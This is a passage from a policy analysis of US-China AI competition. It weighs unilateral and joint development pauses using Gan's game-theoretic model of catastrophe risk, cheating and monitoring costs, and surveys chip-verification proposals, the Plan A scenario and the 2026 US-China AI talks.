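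This argument is strong as long as the chips stay concentrated in America and companies can use them together. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while America couldn't. If four American companies each had a quarter of the national total, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. Under the square-root rule, each company would do research 1.5 times as fast as that project, which leaves little to spare for safety.

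In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and steer companies away from the riskiest work only after a threshold is crossed. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. One of their conditions is that a policy must not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, which is hard for any one-sided slowdown to meet.

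### Why some rules raise the risk

Gan also calculates how well several of these rules work while the follower keeps racing. Without any rule, his scenario has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, mostly from the leader's own AI. The last column shows the results without his assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes.

| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
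|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month halt, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month halt, with all compute for customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| Only older models in AI research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

If the leader had no rival, the last two rules would lower the risk from its own AI from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent respectively. With a rival they do harm, because they barely slow the leader at first and then hold it back when its AI is nearly as good as the best human experts. The follower catches up during that delay, having learned only half as much about safety as the leader, and two very dangerous programmes then run side by side for months.

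In the model, an early halt is safer than a late one because the follower's AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, the leader's is much less dangerous than it will become, and safety researchers use the time to learn things that protect every later system. Compute minimums spread the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls in the dangerous final months.

The AI Futures Project reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. It says "we care most about slowing down late", because the risk is highest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive early or late. If late research were several times as productive, his ranking could change. His ranking also depends on the speed of progress. When he stretches the whole period from 18 months to 36, the best halt begins after about 15 months and still leaves a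 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

The result for the risk ceiling may make the actual proposal look worse than it is, since the AI Futures Project would relax the ceiling if China accelerated. But a ceiling that was relaxed whenever China came close would provide little protection at the end, when the project thinks slowing down matters most.

These results depend most on the assumption about how the danger ends. Gan assumes that the first country to finish can somehow make the other's AI safe, for example by intervening against it. Without that assumption, even the 12-month halt leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, because the careless follower still finishes later. If the follower did as much safety research as a leader racing at full speed, the chance would fall to 62 percent. If it instead kept its own safety programme and adopted half of what the leader learned, the chance would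 be 47 percent. A country that slows down alone therefore has a selfish reason to share its safety research with the follower.

### Customers and revenue

Chinese companies might also use an American slowdown to win customers, as they already do with low prices. According to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, seven of the ten most-used models in July on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight models, including the top six. The newsletter attributes this to price rather than capability. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, adds that customers can adapt these models to their own needs. If the best American models stopped improving, customers would have less reason to pay more for them.

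How much business American companies lost would depend on the form of the slowdown. Limiting research would free compute for serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute and the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so the company could handle more than two and a half times as many requests. It could sell to people it now turns away, or cut prices. A longer delay before release would free no compute and would keep the most attractive products off the market.

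ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue either way, but not necessarily to Chinese ones. A bank could postpone a project until the next American model is ready instead of buying a Chinese one. Chinese companies also need chips to serve new customers, and the November rule makes chips harder to get.

Extra customers could still affect the race. Mint reports that the smaller Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. An American slowdown could hurt them by leaving them less to copy, or help them by making their existing models more competitive. In Gan's model, the follower keeps to a fixed research programme whatever its income, so the model can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

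### The danger of a smaller lead

Even a temporary loss of the US lead might be dangerous. Prasad and Welch wrote *AI Race* in response to a call for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. That race had no finish line, and each side's position mattered at every moment. If Chinese leaders saw that they had caught up and expected to fall behind again, they might feel that they had to act against Taiwan immediately or lose the chance.

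A planned pause would create that situation, since everyone would know that America meant to speed up again. Gan's best result for a country acting alone has the same flaw, because his 12-month halt lasts until the follower has caught up, so the leader has no time left to respond to a surprise. A six-month halt would leave the leader less exposed. In the example with points, the gap would be under half its original size for only four or five months.

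I find the argument about Taiwan weaker for AI than for battleships. Chinese leaders would have to turn models equal to American ones into a military advantage within months, with far fewer chips to run them on. Prasad and Welch make an exception if fears about existential safety become overwhelming.

China could also respond to an American pause by putting more into its own research. Qian doubts that China's supposed advantages in electricity and talent would help much in the time available. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. More chips would help China, so the case for the United States slowing down alone is weakest if export controls fail during the slowdown.

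Others think eight or twelve months is worth little by itself. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible anyway, partly to show China that America is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing.

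## What an agreement between the two countries would need

If the United States and China paused together, neither would catch up while the other stood still, so the pause could last longer than the American lead. In Gan's model, a 12-month halt by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. That is hardly better than the 29 percent after an American halt alone, but extending the joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent after 24 months and about 2 percent after 36.

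These figures are based on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why each side would be tempted to cheat

A joint pause can benefit both countries and still fail, because each would gain more by advancing in secret while the other complied. Gan models this as a four-step game.

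1. The leader proposes how closely to monitor the pause, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. Each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance secretly. If only one advances, inspectors may find out in time or too late.
4. If they find out in time, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

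In Gan's model, each country either advances its AI development or pauses it. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full control of advanced AI is worth a further 4, which the countries share equally unless only one advances and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each country expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone expects 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

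| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each. This result depends on the risk from a single secret programme, which is 20 percent here. If the risk were above 34 percent, a country that cheated would get less than the 2.5 it gets when both stop, even if nobody noticed. The game would then be a stag hunt, and monitoring would only be needed to reassure each side that the other had stopped.

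### How much monitoring is enough

Suppose inspectors catch a secret advance in time with probability *q*. The cheater then ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of a breakout worth 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader. Inspectors who take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within those 12 months, so fairly weak monitoring is enough.

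In Gan's example, this monitoring costs each country 0.86. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so both still come out ahead. An agreement can work if

cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ gain from cooperating,

and this has to be true for both countries. It also has to be in the injured country's interest to restart. In the example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat is believable.

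This kind of deterrence gives limited protection, because a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a cheater in time would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost 5.2, more than three times what the government gains from the agreement.

### Why the agreement weakens with time

Companies keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes it faster. Inspectors then have less time to find the programme, so they have to look harder.

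| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of deterring it, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The gain from cooperating stays at 1.5, so the agreement holds until month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

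| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because the follower would otherwise learn only half as fast. To illustrate, Gan lowers the risk during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, the same proportional cut as in his simulation of a 36-month pause. Cooperating is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, which makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. The 31.8-month figure falls near the end of the planned 36-month pause, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

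A more direct remedy would be for both countries to stop adding compute. A secret programme would then need as long to catch up in the third year of the pause as in the first. But the pause would cost more, because companies would have no new chips to serve customers.

### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in Gan's model has little compute and relies mostly on copying. A follower with more compute catches up faster, so the agreement ends sooner. The table uses Gan's square-root rule to convert his research speeds into compute, and the follower is six months behind in every row.

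| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Months to catch up at the start | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/58 (Gan's example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 1/14 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 1/6 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6.0 | Never begins |
| Equal | 4.4 | Never begins |

IFP's 16-to-1 estimate for the leading American and Chinese companies is close to the row for 1/14, so on these assumptions an agreement between the United States and China would last less than a year. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last about two years.

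If the countries are equal in capability as well as compute, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how large a decisive lead has to be. If six months of full-speed progress are enough, no agreement works at the baseline cost. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if the cheater needs 12 months of progress, and until month 22.8 if it has to complete the whole 18-month takeoff period.

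### What the dates depend on

The catch-up time shortens because compute grows, and this happens in every version of the model in which the cheater needs any time to gain a decisive position. The dates are much less certain. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of AI, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself.

The dates also depend heavily on the level of danger. The game's 40 percent risk from racing is half the 80 percent in his simulation. With the simulated risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating until safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the leader's own risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, its threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the countries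 gain less from pausing, so cooperation ends almost immediately, or after about five months if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position if its rival overtakes it during the pause. In his simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. If finishing first matters most, Chinese cheating would not be decisive in this example, and the United States could tolerate much weaker monitoring.

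The game leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race by mistake. It also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which would give both countries a longer period of cooperation to protect.

### Plan A

The best-developed proposal for a joint pause is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Eventually, every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain joins.

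The pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. Whether the countries could keep to it that long depends partly on how fast compute grows, because the agreement in Gan's example fails once compute has grown about ninefold. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow a thousandfold in five years. If it doubled only every two years, it would grow less than sixfold, and the agreement might survive.

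However, Plan A's starting point makes cheating easier. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. In his model, once AI reaches the level of top experts, research goes ten times as fast with the same compute, so a secret programme could pull ahead much sooner. Plan A would also make research transparent, which would leave the countries closer to equal. An essay on the plan, *total research transparency would be nice*, supports this openness because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them.

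Monitoring may cost far less than Gan assumes in his example, where it uses up more than half of each country's gain from the first day. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Even if all of the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend on AI this year went into data centres, 1 percent would be $6.5 billion. Cutting every American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth far more, $340 billion. If these estimates are even roughly right, the agreement is unlikely to fail for lack of money. It is more likely to fail because inspectors can't find a hidden programme, however much is spent, or because they learn too much while looking.

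### What inspectors would check

Software is easy to hide, so most proposals concentrate on chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, partly by interviewing researchers about their work.

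The simplest checks need no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. Chips could also report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits.

Such a system is practical because a few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Training a model on scattered devices is also very hard. The largest successful attempt reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could enlist secretly.

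The remaining 1 percent of compute could still matter. Rodriguez and Cox say that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with projects run openly. But during a full pause, the open projects would not be advancing. In Gan's model, a follower overtakes a leader that has stopped advancing within a year, using research equivalent to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute plus what it copies. Hidden chips would be less useful if they were spread over many places and countries.

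Barnett points to military data centres as another problem. A government might refuse to let inspectors into them even if it was keeping the agreement, and its rival would then have no way to know whether it was complying. Fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so recruiting them might expose a secret programme. That clue would be much less useful once AI could do the research.

Better algorithms also make the limit on training less useful over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 400 after five years at the slow end of that range, and one chip would be enough in under three years at the fast end. A pause as long as Plan A's would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips.

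Training is much easier to verify than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no country can prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett would therefore stop before anyone trains a model that could automate AI research. Plan A would pause later, when such models already exist, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use even small clusters.

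### Secrets and precedents

An inspector who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn how a company trains its models, or where a military site is vulnerable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this is why arms control is rare.

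Gan's monitoring cost includes the resources used for monitoring but not the secrets that inspections might expose. At the start of his main example, each country gains 0.64 from an agreement after subtracting that cost. If inspection exposed secrets worth more than 0.64 to either country, that country would refuse to join. The United States probably has more to lose because it is ahead, and anything China learned would also speed up diffusion.

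The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons despite this problem. An American assessment of how to verify the START treaty on those weapons covered whether inspectors could collect the information, how much a violation would matter, and whether there would be time to respond. Gan's condition has the same parts. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A violation could also become decisive within months.

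The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, brought in nearly every country. The economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need such terms too, because no authority could force either country to obey it. Two countries would be enough to start the agreement, but a defection by either one could end it.

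### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China opened new talks on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges, which took place during trade consultations, as candid and constructive. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

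The US and Chinese announcements of their dialogue on AI were almost identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both as saying that the purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November.

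In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. There seems to have been no public report of a separate session of the dialogue by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it.

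The clearest result from Shenzhen was the presidents' agreement, as Bessent described it, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

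None of these announcements limits AI development or lets inspectors into a data centre. The incident channel could still help a later agreement by letting a country explain a false alarm before its rival restarted. Shared testing methods could be a first step towards matched safety research. But Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI needed watching but opposed international rules that might "control or stifle" it.

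### China's position

China's leaders support cooperation on AI risks, but their public statements about the talks don't propose slowing AI development. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against those risks and keep AI under human control, the state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

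China's official complaints in November were about chips. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the US rules on rented compute, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

The charge that American restraint would protect American dominance is easier to find among Chinese academics than in these official statements. The Fudan University memo contains a version of it, directed at the campaign against distillation. Critics could make the same charge against a joint pause, because it would freeze the gap while the United States was ahead. Amodei would combine pacing with tighter chip controls, which gives China another reason for suspicion.

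In Gan's model, chip controls help an agreement last by lengthening the time China would need to catch up secretly. But if they also gave the United States 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, China would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end in month 2.9. If China could expect 55 percent, the agreement would last until month 25.7. An agreement may therefore have to offer China something it could not win by racing, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits. Permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips would probably not be enough, because Bessent says China has ordered few of them.
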